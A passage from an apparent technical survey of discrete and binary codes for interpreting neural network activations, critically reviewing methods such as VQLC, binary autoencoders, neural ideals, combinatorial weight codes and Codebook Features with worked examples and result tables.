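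The rounding needs a straight-through estimator, but the method has no codebook vectors to train and no commitment loss. Training pushes the encoder to spread its outputs over the whole grid, because using more codes reduces the reconstruction error. In an image generator with about 1,000 codes, this method used all of them, while vector quantization used 81%, and image quality was nearly the same. Mentzer and colleagues recommend at least five levels per number. *Can quantised autoencoders find and interpret circuits in language models?*, a post about codes for GPT-2's activations, considered this method but kept an ordinary codebook because replacing unused codes had proved useful.

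Residual quantization approximates a vector as a sum of codes chosen one at a time. The first code is the one nearest to the vector, the second is the one nearest to what remains after subtracting the first, and so on. For the activation (3, 1) and the codebook (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) from the first section, the first code is (1, 0), which leaves (2, 1). The second code is also (1, 0), which leaves (1, 1). The sum is (2, 0), with an error of about 1.41. Tamkin and colleagues' method, which sums two different codes, had an error of 2 on the same activation.

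*Residual Quantization with Implicit Neural Codebooks* (2024) describes the usual form of residual quantization, which has a separate codebook for each step. With M codebooks of K entries, a vector takes M × log₂ K bits, rounding log₂ K up to a whole number. Three codebooks of 256 entries store only 768 vectors but allow 256³, or about 16.8 million, combinations. *Autoregressive Image Generation using Residual Quantization* (2022) uses one shared codebook for all steps, so a researcher has to choose only its total size. Because later codes describe the remainders left by earlier ones, the same second code may mean different things after different first codes, and a researcher may have to interpret combinations instead of single entries.

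### Vector Quantized Latent Concepts

Yu and colleagues designed their method, VQLC, to replace the clustering in LACOAT. They tested it in 12 settings, combining four language models with three classification tasks. The models were BERT and RoBERTa, both fine-tuned for the tasks, and Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, which were given the tasks as prompts. The tasks were judging the sentiment of movie reviews, detecting toxic comments and sorting news stories by topic.

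The encoder passes an activation from the model's last layer through a linear transformation and, separately, through a small nonlinear network with 128 hidden units. It then adds the two outputs and normalises the sum. The decoder also combines a linear path with a small nonlinear one. This design is meant to keep the encoder's outputs close to the original activations, which have the same number of dimensions. The codebook has 400 entries, and training uses a moving-average decay of 0.99 and a commitment weight of 0.25. If a code goes unused for 100 steps, VQLC moves it to one of the encoder outputs that the current codes fit worst, moving at most two codes per step.

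VQLC starts its codes at widely separated encoder outputs, chosen by farthest-first traversal. It first picks the output farthest from the mean, then repeatedly picks the output farthest from its nearest already chosen one. Among the points 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10, with a mean of 4.4, it picks 10, then 0, then 2. Yu and colleagues compared this method with a random start in four settings. Farthest-first did better in three, and the random start did better for Qwen on news topics. The random codes came from a uniform distribution, not from the data, so this comparison doesn't show that farthest-first beats starting from randomly chosen encoder outputs.

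After training, VQLC assigns every training token to a code and averages the encoder outputs for each code to get its concept vector. For Qwen on news topics, one code contained the names of baseball players such as "Jeter" and "Ramirez", another contained football clubs such as "Arsenal" and "Chelsea", and a third contained words like "clinical", "cancer" and "vaccine".

**Memory and time.** Yu and colleagues measured the cost on activations of 2,048 numbers each from Qwen:

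| Method | Peak memory | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| VQLC, 500,000 tokens | 2.5 GB | about 9 minutes |
| K-means, 500,000 tokens | 17.5 GB | about 7 minutes |
| LACOAT, 200,000 tokens | 229 GB | about 3.5 hours for 100,000 tokens |

LACOAT failed beyond 200,000 tokens. It ran on CPUs, while VQLC and k-means ran on GPUs, so the running times aren't directly comparable. VQLC uses less memory than k-means because it reads the data in batches. The version of k-means in Lu and colleagues' proof updates its centres one example at a time, so it would have the same advantage without an encoder or decoder.

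VQLC also can't reconstruct activations more accurately than the best possible k-means solution with the same number of codes. Its decoder receives only the chosen code, so 400 codes can produce at most 400 different reconstructions, and k-means places its 400 centres to minimise the same squared error. Any advantage in the quality of VQLC's concepts must therefore come from grouping the activations differently.

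**Effect on predictions.** Yu and colleagues tested whether the model's predictions depend on the concepts. They took the activation from which the model makes its prediction, removed the part along a concept's vector, and measured how much the model's confidence changed. A larger change suggests that the prediction depends more on that concept.

| Task and model | VQLC | K-means | LACOAT |
|---|---|---|---|
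| News, RoBERTa | **0.726** | 0.718 | 0.722 |
| News, BERT | **0.749** | 0.504 | 0.748 |
| News, Llama | **0.028** | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| News, Qwen | 0.195 | **0.203** | 0.196 |
| Reviews, RoBERTa | 0.493 | **0.499** | 0.484 |
| Reviews, BERT | 0.495 | **0.508** | 0.502 |
| Reviews, Llama | **0.060** | 0.023 | 0.041 |
| Reviews, Qwen | **0.090** | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Toxicity, RoBERTa | 0.466 | **0.483** | 0.481 |
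| Toxicity, BERT | 0.479 | **0.482** | 0.480 |
| Toxicity, Llama | **0.123** | 0.050 | 0.080 |
| Toxicity, Qwen | **0.168** | 0.157 | 0.167 |

VQLC is best in seven settings and k-means in five. VQLC averages 0.339, LACOAT 0.333 and k-means 0.308, but two thirds of the gap between VQLC and k-means comes from BERT on news topics, where k-means did unusually badly. VQLC's clearest advantage is on Llama, where it scores more than twice as high as k-means on all three tasks.

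Several of the other differences are small compared with the effect of VQLC's own settings. For RoBERTa on news topics, turning off the replacement of unused codes lowered the score by 0.015, about twice VQLC's lead over k-means there. The table also compares the methods only with each other, not with a random direction or an unrelated concept. In addition, VQLC's concept vectors are averages of the encoder's outputs, but the test removes them from the original activation. The encoder's design keeps the two spaces similar, but the training loss does not require a direction to mean the same thing in both.

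**Judgements by language models.** Yu and colleagues used three language models as judges to rank the three methods' concepts by how well they explained a prediction, with 50 examples per setting. VQLC had the best average rank in eight of the 12 settings, LACOAT in three and k-means in one. In the removal test, VQLC's concepts had the largest effect on Llama's predictions in all three tasks, but the judges didn't rank them best in any. A concept can evidently influence a prediction without looking like a good explanation of it. The judges' rankings also agreed with each other much less on Llama's news topics than in the other settings.

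To compare VQLC with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), Yu and colleagues used Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma-3-4B, newer models for which trained SAEs were available. They turned each SAE into a kind of clustering by grouping tokens that had the same strongest feature and averaging their activations. On Qwen, removing VQLC's concepts changed the model's confidence more than removing the SAE's concepts did in all three tasks. On movie reviews, for example, the change was 0.296 for VQLC and 0.058 for the SAE.

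This gives up much of what an SAE offers, since an SAE normally describes an activation with several features at once. The results were more mixed when Yu and colleagues switched off an SAE's five strongest features directly. On Qwen, this changed confidence by 0.327 in the toxicity task, compared with 0.304 for VQLC, but VQLC had a much larger effect in the other two tasks. On Gemma, the SAE had the larger effect on news topics, 0.229 compared with 0.180. Removing five features is also a larger intervention than removing one concept, so neither comparison is entirely even.

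### Monitoring the training

The reconstruction loss alone may not reveal that a codebook is using too few codes. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* tested a version of its method in which the encoder could replace its input completely instead of changing at most half of it. The best validation loss was 0.033 with or without this limit, but the final codebook perplexity was 211 with the limit and 63 without it. The method's decoder also receives the encoder's outputs from before the codebook lookup, which may explain how it could do well with so few codes.

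The commitment weight needs checking too, because the wide safe range that van den Oord and colleagues found doesn't always hold. On movie reviews, the cross-layer method's perplexity was 210 with a weight of 0.1, 171 with 0.6 and only 24 with 1.0. Enlarging the codebook also has diminishing returns. In another set of tests, going from 400 to 1,200 entries raised the perplexity only from 139 to 185.

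A practical procedure is:

1. Run k-means with the same number of codes on a sample of the activations, and record its reconstruction error on held-out data.
2. Start the codebook from encoder outputs, and train with at least three random seeds.
3. At regular intervals, log the held-out reconstruction error, the perplexity, the share of codes in use, the number of replaced codes, the average length of the encoder's outputs, and their average distance from the chosen codes.
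4. Check the log for these signs of failure:

| Reading | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| The error falls but perplexity stays very low | A few codes do all the work, or information reaches the decoder without passing through the codebook |
| The error stays well above that of k-means | The codes fit the activations poorly |
| The error is well below that of k-means, though each activation gets only one code | Information is bypassing the codebook, or the k-means run got stuck at a poor solution |
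| The encoder's outputs keep getting longer and farther from their codes | The commitment weight is too low |
| Perplexity drops sharply after an increase in the commitment weight | The weight is too high |
| Perplexity barely rises with a larger codebook | The extra entries are mostly unused |
| Replacements continue at a high rate late in training | The codebook is too large, or the method replaces rare codes too soon |
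| Different seeds group the same tokens very differently | The codes depend on the starting point, so a single run is weak evidence of structure in the network |

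## Describing an activation with many on-or-off features

Some networks produce a code of on-or-off values without extra training. In a network that uses the ReLU function, each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Counting a neuron as on when its output is positive gives a code with one bit per neuron.

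### The code that a ReLU network already has

Each neuron in the first layer is on for all inputs on one side of a flat boundary. With two inputs, x and y, the boundary is a straight line. Three neurons that output ReLU(x), ReLU(y) and ReLU(x + y − 1) divide the plane into seven regions, each with its own pattern of bits. The eighth pattern, 001, can't occur, because x + y can't exceed 1 when neither x nor y is positive. With more neurons, more patterns are impossible. Ten lines divide a plane into at most 56 regions, but ten bits can form 1,024 patterns.

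As long as the pattern stays the same, the network computes a single linear formula. Under the pattern 111, the three neurons output x, y and x + y − 1, and under 110 they output x, y and 0. Neurons in later layers cut the regions into smaller ones, and the boundaries these neurons add bend wherever they cross a boundary from an earlier layer. The pattern identifies which formula the network applies, but not the input it is applied to. For example, the inputs (2, 3) and (20, 30) share the pattern 111.

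This code is exact only for ReLU. Most current language models use smoother functions, whose outputs are rarely exactly zero, so a researcher has to choose a threshold for "on".

### The patterns that a class allows

In *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026) use these patterns to describe what a classifier's classes have in common. A class's allowed codes are the patterns that its training examples produce, and every other pattern is forbidden for that class.

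They then translate the list into algebra with a tool from mathematical neuroscience. Each bit becomes a variable that is 0 or 1, with arithmetic modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. Every forbidden pattern has a polynomial that equals 1 for that pattern and 0 for all others. For the two-bit pattern 01, it is (1 − x₁)x₂. The neural ideal of the class contains these polynomials and any sum of their multiples by other polynomials. A pattern is allowed exactly when every polynomial in the ideal equals 0 for that pattern. A few short equations can sometimes replace a long list of forbidden patterns.

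Their worked example is XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In the network they use, x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, x₃ turns on when at least one input is 1, and x₄ turns on when both are. The two true cases have the codes 1010 and 0110, which leaves 14 forbidden patterns. These reduce to four equations:

- x₄ = 0 (the "both" neuron is off)
- 1 − x₃ = 0 (the "at least one" neuron is on)
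- x₁x₂ = 0 (the inputs are not both 1)
- 1 − x₁ − x₂ = 0 (exactly one input is 1)

Yerrapati and colleagues also present a theorem that a network assigns an input to a class if and only if the input's code satisfies that class's equations. The proof assumes that two classes never share a code, which isn't always true. Suppose a hidden neuron outputs x for any positive input x, and the network chooses class A when this output exceeds 0.5. The inputs 0.2 and 0.8 then have the same hidden code, but the network assigns them to different classes.

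For a larger test, they trained a network with hidden layers of 64 and 16 neurons on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. To picture what a neuron detects, they took the difference between the average of all the images that turned it on and the average of those that left it off. They also read the weights from the hidden neurons to the ten outputs and found that each digit depends on a combination of neurons. For example, the third neuron in the last hidden layer counts strongly towards the digit 3, while the eighth counts against it.

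These pictures don't need the algebra, and Yerrapati and colleagues report no accuracy for recognising digits from the equations. Doing so would probably be difficult, because eighty neurons have 2⁸⁰ possible patterns, about 10²⁴, while MNIST has only 60,000 training images. Nearly all forbidden patterns are therefore forbidden only because no training image produced them, and a new image of a 3 could easily produce one. Their second theorem, that the ideal stops changing once the sample is large enough, gives no estimate of how large that is, and would hold even if only the entire training set were large enough.

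### Reading codes from the weights

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, look for codes in a network's weights instead of its activations. They mostly use only the sign of each weight. They propose that a feature's code is a set of neurons that all perform the same small computation. For example, to detect that two inputs are both 1, a neuron can compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). If six neurons do this for the same pair, a later layer can recognise the pair from the six together, even when some of them also respond to other pairs.

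Adler and colleagues trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons to detect whether both inputs were on in any of eight randomly chosen pairs. Among the neurons that count towards a "yes", the two inputs of each pair had nearly identical weights. Inputs 3 and 11 had the code {0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15}, and inputs 9 and 13 had {0, 6, 8, 14}. Neuron 4 responded to four pairs. The network had enough neurons to give each pair one of its own, but training didn't produce that solution. They suspect this is because there are many more solutions with overlapping codes than without.

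Adler and colleagues recovered the hidden formula from the weights alone. For each input, they listed the sizes of its weights to all hidden neurons, then paired it with the input whose list was most similar. When the network had seen enough data to learn its task well, this method identified almost every pair correctly.

The codes also explain when learning fails. In a harder task, each feature required four of ℓ inputs to be on, and the network had j hidden neurons for k features. About half of the neurons count towards a "yes", and about half of their weights are positive, which gives about jℓ/4 positive weights. Each neuron in a feature's code uses four of these weights, so a code can have about jℓ/(16k) neurons on average. With 32 inputs, 32 neurons and 32 features, this is two. The networks began to make errors at around two neurons per feature, and Adler and colleagues found no sign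 that they fell back on another strategy.

Their most demanding test used a network with 128 inputs and 128 hidden neurons, trained to report whether its input contains four ones in a row. For each starting position, they took as the code all "yes" neurons with four consecutive positive weights from there. A code had 12.8 neurons on average and shared 2.4 of them with another code. To decode an input, they declared a run of four present at a position if every neuron in its code was active enough. Over 50 trained networks with 2,000 test inputs each, the results were:

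| | Codes | Network |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 6.82% | 0.71% |
| Missed runs | 7.66% | 1.65% |
| Exact set of positions correct | 82.63% | not part of its task |

The last figure includes inputs without a run, for which the correct answer is an empty set. These inputs make up about half of the test, and the codes were correct for 93% of them, so the codes must have given the exact positions for about 72% of the inputs that contain a run. That is still informative, because the network was not trained to report positions.

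The weights provide the codes, but decoding an input still requires its activations, including how large they are. Adler and colleagues also knew to look for four positive weights in a row because they knew the task, whereas no one has a list of the features to look for in a language model.

### Sparse autoencoders, with and without strengths

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn the features from data. In the simplest version, an activation x passes through two steps:

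f = ReLU(xW_in)

x̂ = fW_out + b

The first step computes f, which holds one strength for each feature. There are perhaps several times as many features as numbers in x. The second step multiplies each strength by that feature's learned direction, a row of W_out, then adds the results and a constant vector b to get x̂. Training minimises the distance between x and x̂ plus a small multiple of the sum of the strengths. This penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so each activation is a sum of relatively few directions. A variant called the top-k SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths.

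The error from replacing a feature's strengths with bits depends on how much the strengths vary. Suppose a feature is on for four tokens, with strengths 1, 2, 3 and 6. A bit records only that the feature is on, so one fixed strength must stand in for all four. The best choice is the mean, 3, which gives an average squared error of 3.5. Leaving the feature out would give an error of 12.5, so the bit preserves 72% of the feature's contribution. In general, if the feature's direction is perpendicular to the others, the preserved share is μ²/(μ² + σ²), where μ is the mean strength when the feature is on and σ is its standard deviation. The bit preserves almost all of the contribution when the strength is nearly constant, and half when σ equals μ.

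An autoencoder trained with bits from the start can reduce the error by using several bits for one feature. If one bit adds 2 whenever the feature is on and another adds 4 more when the strength exceeds 4, the four tokens get 2, 2, 2 and 6, and the error falls from 3.5 to 0.5. The drawback is that two codes describe one feature.

### The binary autoencoder

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an autoencoder of this kind, called BAE. It has the same form as the SAE above, but replaces ReLU with a step function that outputs 1 if its input is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. By default, BAE uses four times as many bits as there are numbers in the activation, which is 8,192 bits for the 2,048 numbers in each layer of the language model Llama 3.2-1B.

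A step function blocks the training signal, as a codebook lookup does. Cho and colleagues get around this with a surrogate gradient, which replaces the step's slope during training with the slope of the sigmoid, a smooth curve from 0 to 1. The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at an input of 0, 0.10 at 2 and 0.007 at 5, so training mostly changes bits that are close to flipping.

Two penalties shape the bits, and both use a whole batch of 512 activations. The first is the entropy of each bit, which measures how unpredictable it is. For a bit that is on with probability p, it is

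H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 for a bit on half the time, 0.47 for one on 10% of the time, and 0.08 for one on 1% of the time. The second penalty is the covariance between each pair of bits, the share of activations with both bits on minus the share expected if they were unrelated. Together, the penalties favour rare features that don't duplicate each other. By contrast, the usual SAE penalty is small for a feature that is weakly on for almost every token. Entropy alone wouldn't prevent such a feature either, since a bit on 99% of the time has the same low entropy as one on 1% of the time. But such a bit carries little information, and it gets little weight in Cho and colleagues' measure of strength, described below.

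As written, the formula has no bias before the step function, so multiplying an activation by any positive number leaves all its bits unchanged. The code can record how strong a feature is relative to the rest of the activation, but not the activation's overall length.

### What the entropy estimate measures

Cho and colleagues use the sum of the single-bit entropies to estimate how much information a set of activations holds. They first tested this on artificial data with a known answer. They chose r perpendicular directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions, with r from 0 to 512, and made each data point by flipping a fair coin for every direction and adding up the chosen ones. Each data point therefore contains exactly r bits of information, and the estimate matched r closely. Without the two penalties, it was too high. (The formula printed in the paper omits the second half of H(p). It would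 give r/2 for r fair bits, so the experiments presumably used the full version.)

This is a favourable test because the data consist of independent bits, as the method assumes. When bits depend on each other, the sum is too high. For example, two fair bits that are always equal have a sum of 2 but contain only 1 bit of information. The covariance penalty would discourage this case, but covariance doesn't capture every kind of dependence. If A and B are fair coins and C is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, any two of these bits are independent, so all covariances are zero. The sum is 3, but the true total is 2 because A and B determine C. Ten fair coins can define 1,023 different bits with no covariance between any pair, which would give a sum of 1,023, about a hundred times the true total of 10.

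The estimate can also understate the information in the activations, because it includes only what the code keeps. Strictly, it is an upper limit on the information in the code.

For their main measurements, Cho and colleagues ran 262,144 texts through Llama 3.2-1B, recorded activations at token positions 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024, and trained a separate BAE for each layer and position. The estimated entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off. Deeper layers had higher entropy and levelled off later, and all the estimates were below 700 bits. Cho and colleagues interpret the plateau as a limit on bandwidth, meaning that each layer can hold only so much information about the context and loses or distorts the rest.

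Counting codes can't confirm these values, because a sample of 262,144 (2¹⁸) activations can show at most 18 bits of entropy, even if every activation has a different code. An estimate of several hundred bits therefore depends on assuming that the bits are independent. One could test this assumption by training a model to predict each bit from the ones before it and adding up the remaining uncertainty on new data. If the total were far below the sum of the bits' individual entropies, the bits would depend on each other in ways the covariances missed.

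Cho and colleagues ran one check on real activations. They gave Llama random sequences of r tokens, with each token drawn from the same two options, so an activation could hold at most r bits about the sequence. The estimates were consistent with this limit, but the researchers consider the test weak because no one knows how many of the r bits reach the activation.

They also studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. They gave Llama movie reviews to classify, preceded by zero to eight solved examples, and measured the entropy of the activation from which the model predicts its answer. The entropy fell as they added examples, even though the prompts got longer. They conclude that the examples help by removing information irrelevant to the task. That is plausible, but the measured entropy could also have fallen because the binary code captured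 less of the activation.

### Does it find better features?

To compare BAE with SAEs, Cho and colleagues needed a measure of how strongly each feature is on, which a bit doesn't provide. They use the distance between the bit and its average, on a logarithmic scale, which is highest when the bit takes an unusual value. For a feature that is on 1% of the time, the distance is 0.99 when it is on and 0.01 when it is off. For a feature that is on 90% of the time, the distance is 0.1 when it is on.

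For every token, they took the ten features with the highest values. A feature counted as active if it appeared often enough in these lists. The language model GPT-4.1 then described what five of the feature's tokens had in common, and judged whether the description fitted up to eight others. The score is the share that fitted. For Llama 3.2-1B, the number of active features and their average score were:

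| Layer | ReLU SAE | Top-k SAE | Gated SAE | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,922 (0.29) | **3,531** (0.45) | 17 (0.29) | 3,012 (0.44) |
| 9 | 1,914 (0.25) | 3,179 (0.46) | 100 (0.60) | **4,675** (0.39) |
| 11 | 2,065 (0.26) | 3,417 (0.45) | 1,226 (0.56) | **5,464** (0.38) |
| 14 | 2,528 (0.22) | 2,702 (0.42) | 2,948 (0.44) | **6,120** (0.32) |

(The gated SAE sets all strengths below a fixed threshold to zero.)

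BAE found the most features in three of these layers and in the one layer tested in the larger Llama 3.2-3B, but the top-k SAE found more in layer 5 and had a higher average score in every layer. In layer 11, multiplying the number of features by their average score gives a rough total of about 2,090 for BAE and 1,540 for the top-k SAE, so at least some of BAE's extra features are meaningful.

BAE's highest-scoring features had clear descriptions, such as nouns for parts of the body. The low-scoring ones included features for word fragments and for function words in similar contexts. One feature responded to tokens ending in "em", but GPT-4.1 wrongly described it as being about trembling because several of the tokens came from "trembled". Cho and colleagues argue that low scores often result from poor descriptions like this one. They also report an average score of 0.57 for BAE's best 3,500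 features in layer 11, but they selected these features by score and compared them with the other methods' complete sets.

The comparison also depends on the threshold and the ranking method. The gated SAE used the same threshold in all layers, which probably explains why it found only 17 features in layer 5. When Cho and colleagues rescaled the ReLU SAE's strengths so that every feature had the same mean and spread, its count rose from 2,528 to 3,962 in layer 14 but fell from 2,065 to 744 in layer 11.

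They reported no significant difference in reconstruction error, but their numbers don't support this for the ReLU SAE. BAE's error was about the same as the ReLU SAE's in layers 5 and 11, but 30 times as high in layer 9 and more than 1,000 times as high in layer 14. It was at most twice the top-k SAE's error in all four layers.

A data compression test also indicates how much information the binary code loses. Cho and colleagues stored only the positions of bits that differed from their usual value, which shrank the layer 11 activations from 16,713 MB to 166 MB. This preserves the whole binary code, so any error in the rebuilt activations comes from the code itself. Their average cosine similarity to the originals was 0.80 in layer 11, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, and 0.68 in layer 5. Cosine similarity ignores length, so these low values must reflect errors in direction,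 although Cho and colleagues attribute them to errors in length. Part of the error may arise because the test used text from books, while BAE was trained on the Pile, a mixed collection.

### Does the strength of a feature matter?

Keeping strengths improves the reconstruction. Cho and colleagues tested this by combining groups of bits into numbers. Two bits, for example, can represent the strengths 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. In layer 11, the error fell from 0.0110 with one bit per feature to 0.0077 with two and 0.0066 with four. The number of active features fell from 5,464 to 2,841, which fits the idea that several single-bit features had been describing different degrees of the same thing. But the number of directions stayed the same, so the versions with more bits per feature also had more bits in total, which may explain some of the improvement.

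Some information also appears to be continuous by nature. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* lists examples from many studies. Days of the week and months lie on loops in the space of activations, years lie on smooth curves, and colours lie on surfaces organised by hue, saturation and lightness. On-or-off features can only cut such shapes into pieces. Suppose each bit records which side of a line through a loop's centre an activation falls on. Four evenly spaced lines create eight arcs, enough to separate seven evenly spaced days. Neighbouring arcs differ by one bit, so the code preserves the order. But no single bit means "Tuesday", and a hue could be up to 22.5 degrees from the middle of its arc. More lines would make the code more precise but harder to read.

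Tamkin and colleagues argue against giving features strengths because strengths can carry information that an interpreter overlooks. Suppose a feature is on for French text, with a strength of about 1 when the text is formal and 2 when it is informal. A researcher who looks only at when the feature is on will label it "French" and miss the second distinction. A binary code can represent that distinction only through differences in which bits are on, and these can at least be counted. But the distinction may be spread over a combination of bits, and 8,192 bits allow a great many combinations.

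BAE describes a frozen network, so later layers can still use the strengths that the bits leave out. Reconstruction error is only indirect evidence of whether they do, because the size of the error may not match how much the model uses the missing information. A more direct test is to run the rest of the model on the rebuilt activations, with and without the strengths, and measure how much its predictions change in each case.

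### If neurons are already readable

Learned features add less when the network's own neurons are already readable. Based on a preliminary audit, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons have one main job. According to extracts thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, about 7% more have two related jobs, and about 2–4% remain unexplained.

Cammarata attributes neurons that seem to mix concepts to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops offshoots from its original meaning during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another responded mostly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text, which contained "pr" words once decoded or translated.

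The improvement over earlier work is large but hard to measure. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, and now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. thezvi notes that the 1.7% and the 90% are not directly comparable. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. For example, whether the "iy" neuron has one meaning or three depends on whether a shared history counts as a shared meaning.

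Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still have several unrelated meanings and express only one at a time. In that case, its activation alone wouldn't reveal which meaning applies, but the context might.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs, and used the neurons to trace which parts of a model cause its behaviour. This removes one of the main reasons for training an SAE on MLP neurons, which was to describe each activation with fewer active parts.

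Results differ for some other networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, the main directions of variation across many neurons gave more complete and understandable explanations than single neurons did. Adler and colleagues' small network is another counterexample. Its neuron 4 responded to four pairs of inputs chosen at random, so the pairs had no common meaning to generalise from. Real text and images contain many related concepts, which may be why the mix of concepts in a neuron looks less arbitrary in large models.

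The case for learned features remains strong for the residual stream. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes how Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore studied the output layers of four families of language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. These layers compare the final residual stream with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The models represent far more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the vectors overlap. The overlap is inversely proportional to the model's width, as superposition predicts. The activations that Cho and colleagues encoded also come from the residual stream, so readable MLP neurons don't make BAE redundant.

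Learned codes are also useful in layers where the neurons are interpretable. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, so a list of which ones are on for each token would be very long. A codebook or a smaller set of bits can shorten the list by grouping neurons that act together, and researchers can then use the neurons' meanings to check what each code stands for.

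## Fine-tuning a network to compute with codes

A frozen network can still use information that its codes leave out. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin et al., ICML 2024) prevents this by fine-tuning the network so that its next stage receives the codes in place of the activation.

### The procedure

Codebooks go in a transformer's attention heads and MLP blocks. Each attention head produces a vector for each token, and the head's codebook comes just before a weight matrix converts this vector into the head's contribution to the residual stream. An MLP block's codebook comes just before the block adds its output to the residual stream. The residual stream has no codebook, because an unbroken stream makes deep networks easier to train.

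Each codebook usually has 10,000 codes. The network normalises the incoming activation, then passes on the sum of the k codes with the highest cosine similarity to it, as in the first section's example.

The largest model that Tamkin and colleagues trained has 410 million parameters and 24 layers with 16 heads each. With a codebook on every head, the model has 384 codebooks and 3.84 million codes. Setting k = 8 makes 3,072 codes active for each token. Each head's vector has 64 numbers, so the codebooks add about 246 million numbers to the model.

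Training minimises the sum of two losses with equal weight. The first is the ordinary language-modelling loss, the average negative log probability of the actual next token. The straight-through estimator lets this loss train the layers below each codebook. The second is the mean squared error between the codebook's output and its input. Cosine similarity does not depend on vector length, so without this second loss the codes often grew during training and made it unstable. A stop-gradient ensures that the second loss changes only the codes, because also letting it change the activations damaged the model's abilities. Training therefore has no counterpart to the VQ-VAE's commitment loss.

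When k is greater than 1, the second loss trains the codes to add up to the activation, so no single code has to resemble it. For example, if the activation is (3, 1) and the codes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the codes sum to (1, 1). The sum's first coordinate is 2 too low, and both codes get the same correction. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves them to (1.2, 0) and (0.2, 1), which sum to (1.4, 1). Unlike in k-means, a code's vector is then not the average of the activations that share it.

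Both the pretrained starting point and the continued training of the whole network matter. Tamkin and colleagues compared four ways of training models with codebooks on their attention heads. The scores are the share of next tokens that the model predicted correctly or, for the state machine described below, the share of valid moves:

| Training | Children's stories, 1 layer | State machine, 4 layers | Wikipedia, 24 layers |
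|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained start, everything trained | 57.9% | 96.4% | 46.2% |
| Random start, everything trained | 55.7% | 52.4% | 38.5% |
| Model fixed, codebooks trained to predict tokens | 47.1% | 58.5% | 31.2% |
| Model fixed, codebooks trained to rebuild activations | 51.7% | 43.4% | 28.4% |

Training the codebooks alone worked much worse in all three settings. The original network's activations evidently don't fit the codes well, and the good results depend on changing the network so that they fit. The size of the gap is uncertain because Tamkin and colleagues didn't tune each variant thoroughly. On children's stories, codebooks trained only to rebuild activations predicted tokens better than codebooks trained to predict tokens, which suggests that better tuning could improve at least one of these results.

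MLP blocks were harder to compress than attention heads, and raising k helped less and less. Tamkin and colleagues therefore tried grouped codebooks, which split a block's output into equal chunks and give each chunk its own smaller codebook. In the 410-million-parameter model, they used 16 chunks of 64 numbers, with k = 64 for each chunk. Next-token accuracy rose to 48.5%, from 42.5% for a single codebook with k = 100. But this setup uses 1,024 active codes per token in every layer, as many as there are numbers in the vector they replace, so a person would have as many items to read as before.

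### A machine with known states

No one has a complete list of the features a model of ordinary text should represent, so Tamkin and colleagues built a dataset with known hidden structure. The data comes from a machine with 100 states, each with ten randomly chosen, equally likely successors. The states are numbered 00 to 99, and the model sees only their digits. For example, the path 18, 00, 39 becomes the six tokens 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. To predict well, a model has to join pairs of digits into states and learn which states can follow which.

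The model is a transformer with four layers, four attention heads per layer and activations of 128 numbers. Its performance depended heavily on where the codebooks went and how many codes were active:

| Codebooks | Loss | Next token correct | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.179 | 46.4% | 96.8% |
| Attention, k = 1 | 1.180 | 46.3% | 96.4% |
| Attention and MLP, k = 1 | 1.269 | 45.3% | 63.7% |
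| Attention and MLP, k = 4 | 1.204 | 46.0% | 76.3% |
| Attention and MLP, k = 16 | 1.183 | 46.3% | 91.5% |
| Attention and MLP, k = 128 | 1.178 | 46.4% | 95.8% |

The last column is the share of transitions in the model's generated sequences that the machine allows. Picking states at random would give 10%. The loss understates much of the damage because most of the loss comes from the machine's randomness. Each choice among ten equally likely states adds ln 10, or about 2.30, to the loss, spread over two tokens, so even a perfect model would have a loss of about 1.15. An increase of only 0.09 in the loss accompanies a fall in valid transitions from 96.8% to 63.7%.

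Tamkin and colleagues analyzed this weakest model, with k = 1 and codebooks everywhere, in detail. Its codes are the easiest to read because each codebook has exactly one active code. In the first MLP block, the codes identify the current digit. In the other three blocks, some codes mark states. For example, code 2543 in the third block is active on the 0 of state 40. Other codes mark a state together with the first digit of the next one. The machine allows 686 such combinations, so a layer with 128 neurons can't give each one its own neuron.

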